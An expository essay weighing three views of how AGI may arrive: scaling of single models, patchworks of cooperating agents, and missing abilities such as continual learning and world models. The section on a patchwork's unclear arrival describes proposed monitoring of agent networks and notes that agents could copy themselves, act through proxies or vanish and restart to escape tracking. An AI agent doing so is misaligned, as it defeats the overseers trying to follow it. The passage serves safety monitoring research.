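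Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model (N) and a longer training run (D). The best choice is to increase N in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both parts of the reducible error then shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), an exponent of about −0.155.

A developer with ten times the compute would therefore use about 2.9 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens. This multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.155), a cut of 30 per cent. Halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute. The total error falls proportionally less. At the budget Hoffmann and colleagues used for their largest model, the formula gives a total error of about 1.92, and ten times the compute would reduce that to about 1.85.

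Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on model size, but Hoffmann and colleagues' results favoured increasing size and training data in equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

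The original fit was faulty because the software stopped searching for the best values too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. With the corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 34 per cent. This is slightly better for scaling, but the new fit also raises E to 1.8172, which leaves less error to remove.

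A more serious worry is that scaling laws may extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well, but predicts large runs from small ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments rather than universal theorems. The regularity may come from the data as much as from the networks, in which case random data would produce a curve with a different shape. Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, suggests that networks first learn the patterns that explain most of the data, then weaker ones, so each further gain is harder to achieve.

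### Why prediction might require understanding

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, persuaded the essayist Gwern Branwen that these curves led towards general intelligence. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes how a model improves during training. Its prediction error starts at 8 bits per character, which amounts to guessing at random. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the error to around 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. The model's sentences begin to make sense at about 2 bits, compared with a human error of roughly 0.7 bits.

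The remaining improvements are tiny on average but hard to achieve. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. A model gains even less from getting right whether a character who died ten sentences ago can still speak, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because a model can gain them only through reasoning and knowledge of the world.

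A model could in principle reach a low error by memorising its training data. Gwern replies that memorising is the easier solution only when the dataset is small. A network can store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, but it cannot store every sum on the internet. With enough varied data, the general procedure takes less space than memorising, so training favours it.

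Gwern derived the *strong scaling hypothesis* from this. It holds that once researchers have a simple design that scales, they need only train ever larger versions of it on ever more varied data. The *weak scaling hypothesis*, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and that large amounts of compute help them search for those algorithms.

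Gwern also admitted that the argument had always felt like "a magic trick". A model with a low enough error would have to be intelligent, but reaching that error might take more text than exists, or a network far too large to build. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt without having been trained to do so. But Gwern knew of no one who had made a numerical prediction of when this ability would appear, or who could say what the next drop in error would bring. Gwern asked in the essay whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards models 100 times larger that also learned from video and by reinforcement, and in October 2025 added the answer "Roughly, yes."

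### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a broader version of the hypothesis in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said he still held it in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The hypothesis holds that clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of compute, the amount, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, enough numerical stability to keep training running smoothly, and a training objective that works at any scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards.

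Amodei told Patel that pretraining was still bringing gains, and that reinforcement learning now showed the same pattern. Other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, and Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks. Under this pattern, each further gain takes more training than the last. If every tenfold increase in training added 10 points to a score, going from 50 to 80 would take a thousand times as much training.

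The evidence for scaling reinforcement learning is also thinner than for pretraining. Patel objected that it had no publicly known scaling law. Six months later, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, likewise reported knowing of no public law as well established as Chinchilla's (*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, 2026). The companies probably have their own studies, but outsiders can't check those curves as they could check the Chinchilla fit.

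According to Genewein and colleagues, reinforcement learning and other later stages of training have begun to use at least as much compute as pretraining. Test-time compute helps only to some degree, and it is harder to use with very large models. This has changed how developers apply the Chinchilla results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of answering questions afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends.

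### How fast compute is growing

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used these trends to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that anyone who keeps being surprised by AI should "just start counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. According to an abstract of his argument in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), physical compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by another half, for a combined tenfold increase each year. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", such as turning chatbots into agents. By his comparison, models had gone from a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-school pupil in four years, and a second jump of that size could produce AGI.

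Genewein and colleagues' 2026 estimate also puts annual growth in effective compute at about tenfold (1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms). At that rate, effective compute would grow 100,000-fold in five years, but small changes in the assumptions would greatly change that figure.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues' rounded figure | 10 | 100,000 |
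| The same factors without rounding | 11.25 | 180,000 |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year, a higher estimate they cite | 22.5 | 5.8 million |
| Physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 | 24,000 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 1,800 |

The 2.5-fold figure for physical compute comes from *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown at that rate since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Multiplying Genewein and colleagues' hardware and spending factors gives a higher rate, 3.75. The largest training runs have grown faster than either rate, by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, partly because developers run more chips together and train for longer.

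If the original Chinchilla fit held over a 100,000-fold increase, which is a very long extrapolation, about five-sixths of the reducible error would disappear. Nearly half of that increase, measured in orders of magnitude, is due to better algorithms rather than more machines, so "scaling alone" includes a great deal of research. Genewein and colleagues attribute the algorithmic gains mostly to many small improvements.

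Several of Aschenbrenner's predictions have come true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article that lists them, including spending on AI infrastructure to rival the US defence budget and models that outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. These successes support his forecasts of investment and progress more than his conclusion that AGI will follow. His latest forecast, reported in *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026), is bolder. He wrote in an investor letter of 24 November 2026 that 2027 could bring roughly three years' worth of progress because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He has a large financial stake in being right, since he runs a hedge fund that bets on AI. The fund lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September.

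### Limits on data, power, chips and money

*Data.* By Genewein and colleagues' figures, physical compute would grow about 740-fold in five years. If developers used all of it for pretraining and increased model size and training data by the same factor, they would need about 27 times as much data as now. GPT-6 Astra was already trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

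Supporters of scaling reply that models can produce new data by acting in simulations and in the real world, where they can try things and be rewarded for what works. Video, audio and images are further sources. Genewein and colleagues warn that today's models can get worse when trained on text written by models, and leave open whether more capable ones would. Developers also buy data, and Millidge describes a large industry that pays people to carry out difficult tasks and record their thinking, because examples of proving a new theorem or building a whole program are rare online.

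*Power and chips.* Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. Developers can build a site of that size in about two years, and Epoch AI expects present trends to continue through 2030. By its figures, the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That growth of a little over twofold a year would lag behind the fivefold growth of the largest training runs. To keep up the fivefold pace, developers would have to give single runs a larger share of their chips, spread them over several sites or train for longer.

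Supporters of scaling argue that greater efficiency can ease shortages of chips and energy. Designs that use only part of a network for each token need less compute and energy, and better algorithms help even when chips are scarce. But these gains would not quickly make up for the loss of Taiwan's chip plants. Amodei lists an invasion of Taiwan and missile strikes on the plants among the few events that could delay AI by ten years.

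Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend $525 billion in five years. Supporters of scaling point to growing revenue. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, and that the company had added a few billion more in January 2026 alone. He also said this growth could not continue forever, because "the GDP is only so large".

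Growth this fast makes it dangerous to order compute years ahead. If a company buys enough chips for another year of tenfold growth and its sales only triple, the bill could ruin it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, gives this as the reason Anthropic invests more cautiously than its chief executive's forecasts suggest.

Revenue has also grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. *How did Leopold do* (March 2026), a review of his predictions conducted largely by Anthropic's Claude, called revenue his clearest miss. He had forecast an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026, and the best figure at the time of the review was $60 billion. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion by July, but for OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

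### From lower error to general ability

Even if enough compute becomes available, the argument still depends on lower prediction error leading to general ability. This is its weakest step, because the scaling laws for pretraining describe only how well a model predicts a particular body of text.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data, and the error there fell along with the error on the training data, with a roughly constant gap between them. Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher is stronger evidence because it was measured on tasks and not just prediction. Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of examination questions, more than 7 points above Gopher, although both models used the same compute. But Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so it could be expected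 to do better in exams whether or not it reasoned better.

Millidge doubts that the link will hold at larger scales. A model learns its dataset, which may not be what its developers want it to learn. When models were weak, getting better at predicting web pages also made them better at mathematics, since the web contains some mathematics. At larger scales, improvements in prediction no longer match improvements in the skills developers want, because a model will pick up forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns anything about AI research. The text that is hardest to predict is also not always the deepest. Good models often predict difficult mathematics more accurately than a stranger's blog, where the writer may wander off the subject or name friends the model has no information about. Some of Gwern's last bits may therefore be hard to gain even though they are not deep.

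Developers have responded by changing the data. Millidge says that nobody now trains in the Chinchilla style on plain web text, and that carefully chosen data explains much of why small recent models outperform huge older ones. He thinks scaling as Kaplan and Hoffmann described it accounts for a fairly small part of recent progress.

Amodei's hypothesis included the quality and breadth of data as factors from the start. He recalled that GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow range of fiction, did not generalize well to other kinds of text. General ability appeared with GPT-2, after OpenAI trained on a broad collection of web pages. The model could continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression, which nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

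Patel pressed Amodei on why companies pay to train models on particular applications such as Slack if models are about to learn on the fly as people do. Amodei answered that this training is meant to provide enough variety for general skill to emerge, as it did in pretraining, not to cover every skill one by one. A fair test would be whether models trained this way also improve at kinds of work that their developers left out.

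Amodei is 90 per cent confident that within ten years there will be AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center", well beyond the ability of the median human. He attributes about half of his remaining doubt to wars and other shocks. The rest concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he says he already sees skills carry over to them from tasks that a program can grade.

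Others closer to the sceptical side share this worry. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge described a future in which AI excels at everything people put into a test or a training environment but still falls short on real work. He thinks this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI and find it rather dumb a month later, but he could not say how many times the cycle would repeat.

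Genewein and colleagues report "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe, including test-time compute and tools, will not be enough for human-level AGI. They expect it to need additions such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning during use), which they class as developments of current methods rather than a break with them. Amodei suspects that much of this will prove unnecessary, because a model with a million-token context can already learn a good deal within that context. If developers add a new kind of memory and scale it up, he could call the result another success for scaling, while a critic could call the memory the missing ingredient. The scaling hypothesis is therefore testable only if its supporters specify in advance what developers may add.

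## The case that general ability will come from combining many systems

Supporters of scaling expect general ability to appear in one very large model. Other researchers think it may appear first in a network of models, tools and agents, none of them general by itself. On this view, AGI could arise much as a car company can design a car even though no employee understands every part of the car.

### General intelligence as a set of services

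The fullest early version of this view is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued for thinking of advanced AI in terms of the services it performs, such as translation, image recognition and search, rather than as a single mind with its own goals. Developers build each service for a limited task, and a complex service can call on simpler ones. He named the full set Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The set would be general because it includes the service of developing new services, so it could handle unfamiliar tasks that a fixed set could not.

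Drexler pictured tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. Software would turn a request into a list of numbers that encodes the kind of task, its subject and the speed required, then look for the service whose numbers are closest. He noted that the online retailer Alibaba already used this kind of search to recommend products across billions of items and customers. If no service covered the task, the software would pass it to a slower, more expensive service that adapts an existing system or trains a new one. To translate a rare dialect, for example, that service might adapt the one for a related language.

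Drexler expected this arrangement because he thought machines would benefit from specialisation for the same reasons people do. People can learn organic chemistry without learning financial management, and a chemical company's chemists and accountants need to exchange only limited information. He gave the example of a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small sub-networks. Nobody assigned the sub-networks specialities, but during training they came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning. However, they all belonged to one model, so the example also shows that a single model can divide labour internally.

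*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of machine experts would be as genuinely intelligent as a person, because human intelligence is itself mostly narrow expertise. Some people would still not call a collection of specialists generally intelligent. The paper's argument is persuasive if AGI means doing most economically valuable work, since an employer cares only whether the job gets done. If AGI means learning new skills as efficiently as a person, as Chollet proposes, the archipelago is not enough, and the case for AGI then depends on how well the service that develops new services works.

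### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to agents built on language models in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, and suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents with complementary skills and tools, each of which falls short of AGI. *Holos* (2026), which presents a very large system of this kind, also describes AGI as a property of a whole "intelligent ecosystem".

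Their example is a financial analysis shared among four agents, none of which has all the skills it requires. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

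The example explains delegation well, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. By late 2026 a single model in a good harness could search, read filings and run code, so the four agents could equally be one agent with three tools. A patchwork matters more when its members have abilities that no developer can easily combine in one system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the harness can create such differences in ability. A company building an agent for tax law might add the rules of the field and a fixed order of reasoning, which would make the agent better at tax work but could make it worse at other things. If many companies did this for different trades, their agents would have complementary strengths without anyone planning it.

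The agents would also need a way to find and instruct one another. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, published in 2024, standardizes how AI systems connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardizes how agents connect to each other. Linking every pair among 100 agents would take 4,950 custom connections, but with a common protocol each agent needs only one interface. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents, though slow adoption by firms would delay the effect.

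A patchwork might not need a central orchestrator. In a market, an agent that can't value a patent could pay one that can. Prices would show which skills were scarce, so the agents could allocate work sensibly even if none of them had an overview. Agents could also form something closer to a company, with common aims and a settled division of work.

### Cost and coordination

The economic argument for a patchwork is that frontier models are expensive and most jobs do not need everything they can do, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support many specialised agents, and expect developers to put more effort into the routers that choose among them. Carrigan (2026), in *Will models fine-tuned to particular domains start consistently outperforming frontier models*, quotes an account of one such specialist. The investment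 firm Bridgewater fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on a narrow set of tasks from its investors' daily work. The fine-tuned model significantly outperformed frontier models at a fourteenth of the cost. Prompts written by the firm's experts had also helped, but accuracy with them had stayed below 80 per cent.

At that ratio, a job that costs $14 on a frontier model costs $1 on the specialist. Even if the specialist failed one time in ten and the company then repeated the job on the frontier model, the average cost would be only $2.40. But this works only if the company notices the failures. If the specialist made undetected mistakes in an extra 5 per cent of jobs, and each mistake cost $300, the mistakes would cost an average of $15 a job, which is more than the $13 saved by using the specialist.

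A network of agents might be able to do things that the best single model cannot if it drew on the private knowledge of thousands of firms. Other developers cannot train on Bridgewater's private records or its staff's working habits, for example. The low cost of agents explains why companies would use many of them, but not why a network would be more capable than a single model.

Digital agents could also coordinate better than people. If each manager can supervise ten people, a director needs two layers of middle managers to reach a thousand workers, and instructions can get distorted on the way. A coordinating agent could communicate with all thousand workers directly. Agents can exchange information much faster than people, and copies of one model are less likely to pursue conflicting goals. Genewein and colleagues add that copying preserves an agent's memory as well as its program. A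 company could train one specialist, start as many copies as it needed and stop them when demand fell.

However, copies that coordinate easily because they are alike lack complementary skills. According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups achieve more than individuals by working in parallel and by combining different specialities. Today's AI collectives benefit mostly from working in parallel, since their specialists are often just the same model given different prompts. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical models can be more intelligent than its members, and researchers have begun to test this.

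### A mathematical argument for many agents

In *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove that specialists can avoid a limit that constrains any single model. They begin with the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem does not help their case, because it applies equally to a router with a set of agents, which is also a learning algorithm. The average also includes problems that are pure noise, whereas Liao and colleagues say that real tasks have structure. The theorem shows only that a learner needs assumptions that suit the problems it faces, and none of their later proofs depends on it.

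Their main argument concerns what they call the "Average Trap". A single model has one set of weights for every task, and the best weights for one task may be bad for another. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and faces two equally common tasks with errors (θ − 1)² and (θ − 5)². The best compromise is θ = 3, which gives an error of 4 on each task. Two specialists with weights of 1 and 5 would make no errors. In general, the single model's extra error is roughly

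Σ (αₖ/2) × (θ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ), summed over all tasks k

Here αₖ is how common task k is, θₖ is the best set of weights for it, and Hₖ measures how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from θₖ.

A large network may be able to avoid this problem because it can often tell from the input which task it faces. If the model in the example had two weights, one for each task, it would make no errors either. Liao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that any change from the best weights for a task increases the error on that task. Very large networks usually have many equally good settings for a task, and some of these may suit other tasks too. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the error in real networks does not follow the simple pattern they assume, but reply that a penalty remains wherever tasks require conflicting changes to the weights. That is reasonable, but only measurements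 could show whether the penalty is large enough to matter.

They also argue that specialists need less training data. Suppose the whole range of problems varies along D dimensions, but each of K families of tasks varies along at most d. With N training examples, they estimate the errors as

single model: N^(−1/D)

K specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

If D = 20, d = 4 and K = 10, then to reach an error of 0.1 the single model needs 10²⁰ examples and the specialists need 10⁸, ignoring constants.

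This gap comes from assumptions that favour the specialists. Liao and colleagues assume that the specialists have the correct division of tasks and almost perfect routing, while the single model has to cover all 20 dimensions "in the absence of structural assumptions". A single model that discovered the families of tasks during training would need far fewer than 10²⁰ examples. Mixture-of-experts models, such as the 2017 translation network, already send inputs to specialised parts of one model, and Liao and colleagues agree that the principle is the same. They argue that separate agents can do more because agents can reason over many steps, use outside tools and pass work along more complicated routes.

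The calculation also assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. In an appendix, Liao and colleagues relax this with a quantity γ, the share of a task's dimensions that it has in common with all the others. The data that specialists need, divided by the data that a single model needs, is then proportional to

K^d × ε^((1 − γ)(D − d))

where ε is the target error. They conclude that specialists keep their advantage whenever γ is below 1. That is true as the target error approaches zero, but not for every error one might accept in practice. In the example above, the advantage disappears at γ = 0.75, and at γ = 0.9 the specialists need about 250 times *more* data than the single model. Language, arithmetic and general knowledge help with nearly all office work, so a large overlap is plausible.

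Adding agents makes it harder to choose the right one. Liao and colleagues therefore expect an ideal number of agents. With fewer, the agents would be too little specialised, and with more, there would be too many routing mistakes. Their formula supports this only if dividing the work more finely also makes each part simpler. If d stays the same, every extra agent increases the error.

Finally, they consider agents that pass work to one another. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If checks between the steps raised each to 99 per cent, the whole job would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend placing judges, votes and other checks after long chains of work and before critical decisions. They blame the frequent failures of current multi-agent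 systems on badly designed connections, but their theorem covers only well-designed networks, so it cannot predict how often real ones will succeed. Their mathematics gives a good reason to divide up work when tasks differ greatly and someone knows where to divide them, but it does not show that a single model cannot reach AGI.

### No clear moment of arrival

A developer can test a new model before releasing it, but nobody would release a patchwork AGI as a single product, because its component systems would belong to many companies and change from day to day. Its abilities might build up slowly, or they might jump when someone introduced an orchestrator that divided work better, even without a new model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not at first recognise what had happened.

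Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members could solve alone, across a range wide enough to meet some standard of general intelligence. Monitors would track the most complex tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, and how quickly new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also map which agents communicate with each other and look for stable, closely connected groups, which the paper calls "intelligence cores". For example, a planner, a document reader and a programmer might begin to work mainly with one another and succeed at jobs in law, logistics and chemistry. If general ability arrived gradually, the rate of improvement would be more informative than any single threshold.

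The map of connections between agents is weak evidence of general ability on its own, because the agents in a payroll system would also form a stable group. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore pay most attention to sudden improvements in problem-solving that coincide with growing resources and closer coordination. These would be difficult to track, since agents can copy themselves, act through proxies, or disappear and start again. Monitors would also need records of the agents' dealings, which is one reason the researchers want agents to trade inside supervised markets. To test whether a group can do more than its members can alone, evaluators would have to give the best single agent the same tools, time and total compute as the group. Otherwise, a group that was merely faster might look more capable.

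### Whether a stronger model would absorb the parts

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 online post, objects that Drexler left out foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. Automating ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion separately, but $1.009 trillion with the general model. A few companies' models would therefore underlie most services. In the comments, one reader observed that the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models instead of a modular world. Since all copies of a model have the same memories and much the same values, the reader thought they were closer to one system than to a society. The post's author replied that general models could still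 take specialised roles, as people do.

The objection is strong against training a separate system for every task, but weaker against combining systems. The post predicts that specialists will survive because smaller models cost less to run, and translation needs much less general ability than a chief executive's job. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later restatement of the services model, takes large language models into account and still treats general intelligence as a property of systems of services.

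A network can also include the strongest model available and, with good routing, do whatever that model can do plus anything the other members add. A better model therefore improves the network, and the hypothesis depends on how much the other members still contribute. Single models can already do much of the work that was divided up in the financial example, but private knowledge and access to restricted systems are harder for them to absorb. If these matter for enough kinds of work, a network could reach AGI while its best member fell short. Otherwise, the patchwork stage might be brief or never happen.

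### People inside the network

A network that can consult human experts can do anything those experts can do, so it might pass a test of general ability only because of their help. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial. They therefore consider how much the people do and who is in charge. They would call the network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and use people only for narrow specialist or physical tasks. A network that planned a clinical trial and paid nurses to draw the blood might qualify, but it would not if people chose what to study and organised the trial.

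This criterion excludes a form of AGI that Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe, a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". If people do the orchestrating, the agents are not solely responsible for coordination, so the economy does not meet even the weaker test.

A network of agents may rely on people for general cognitive ability even if each request it makes to a person is narrow. It might ask thousands of people one small question each, such as whether a contract clause looks odd, and so get the judgement it lacks. Evaluators could check for this by withholding human help from a random sample of jobs. If the only jobs to fail were those that needed physical work or a legal signature, the agents would be supplying the general cognitive ability themselves. If jobs failed in every field, people would be supplying much of it.

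## The case that something essential is still missing

Several well-known researchers think present training methods leave out at least one basic ability that neither larger models nor better teams of models will supply, though they disagree about which ability it is. They therefore reject an assumption shared by supporters of scaling and supporters of patchworks, that today's models are adequate building material for AGI. Two of the critics, Rich Sutton and Yann LeCun, have founded companies to build what they say is missing, so they have a financial stake in the argument, as do the developers they criticise.

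### Learning during use

Sutton now runs Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they complain that a language model's weights never change once people start using it. The model forms new concepts during training and then stops. A user can put new information into the context, but Javed says this changes only the model's current state. Sutton finds it odd that anyone expects a PhD's expertise from something that no longer learns.

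They think continual learning is necessary because in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", a claim they call the big world hypothesis (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The world contains many other agents, each perhaps as complex as the first, so no agent can hold an accurate model of all of it. Each agent has to approximate, and an approximation that suits one part of the world will fail in another. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that such an agent may be unable to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one.

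A model with one fixed weight for two different tasks has to compromise between them, as in the "Average Trap". If the tasks come in long stretches, a model that keeps learning can move its weight to the best value for each task in turn. Supporters of scaling would add a second weight. Sutton and Javed reply that the world will always contain more such differences than any model can store.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If the hypothesis is right, an agent trained on enough varied simulations might cope with the real world without further learning. The two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because a model could capture the general laws of the world very well and still have no information about what a client decided yesterday.

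Sutton also calls synthetic data, which developers generate artificially to train models, "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Specialists would have to work out what data to generate before a network could learn from it, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need those specialists. Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected that new self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers had to find and fix each mismatch between the simulator and real roads, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. His answer becomes somewhat weaker if AI takes over that engineering, as it has taken over much programming.

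Developers cannot simply leave training switched on, because learning something new can damage what a network learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose a model predicts a customer's discount by adding two weights. The first weight is 10 and applies to every customer. The second is 0 and applies only to Polish customers. The model is then trained on a Polish customer whose actual discount is 14. Ordinary training might split the correction of 4 equally, making the weights 12 and 2. The prediction for Polish customers is now right, but the prediction for everyone else has risen from 10 to 12.

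Sutton says this is "totally curable". He would first give every weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error, and have the network learn the step sizes too. With step sizes of 0.01 and 0.99, the weights in the example would become 10.04 and 3.96. The Polish prediction would still be 14, and the others would hardly change. He would also use an algorithm called continual backprop. Ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually uses up their variety, so continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and training then determines which are useful. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes the larger design, in which the agent also keeps creating its own abstractions and uses them to plan.

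Javed thinks these methods could work for language models, but only if developers train a new model from scratch, because it must learn how to learn along with everything else. He expects results to get worse before they get better, and says large companies are too committed to their products to accept that. His expectation about results is plausible, but it means poor early results would not count against the method.

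### Predicting the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the agent's actions.

LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Most information about the real world is much less predictable. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because it has a fixed list of them, but no such list is practical for video. Even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Much of the detail in a video, such as how each leaf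 on a tree will move, is also unpredictable and useless to a driver.

LeCun therefore favours predicting an abstract summary of the next moment instead of every pixel. If sₜ is the summary of the present situation and aₜ an action, the model learns a function f such that

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

For a car, s might include the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and a might be braking or changing lane. The agent runs several sequences of actions through f and chooses the one that ends closest to its goal. LeCun said in a talk reported by Brown University (2026) that such models would have to learn from noisy images, video, audio and scientific data. In another talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he listed further requirements, including lasting memory, reasoning, planning at several levels of detail, and safety that comes from the design instead of fine-tuning.

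LeCun's main evidence is that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as calling language models "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video and industrial sensors. This is a serious objection to calling them AGI if the term includes physical work. If it covers only cognitive tasks, LeCun also has to show that weak physical understanding holds back thinking. Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI, reports LeCun's broader view in *AI for the Real World*, which is that today's models are useful but will "absolutely" not reach human-level intelligence.

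GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are some evidence against that claim, because the model worked out the rules and planned its moves, though in small worlds with fixed rules. Sutton told Huang that AI had no examples of learning a model and then planning with it, although he suspected there might be an odd exception. DeepMind's MuZero is one, since it learned its own model of chess and Go without being given the rules and used that model to plan. Javed's narrower claim is easier to defend. He said no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself, such as treating "fly to another city" as one step instead of predicting the next millisecond.

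### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. He did not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, and contrasted that student with one who does well after 100 hours and goes on to have the better career. Sutskever said he had ideas for closing this gap but would not discuss them.

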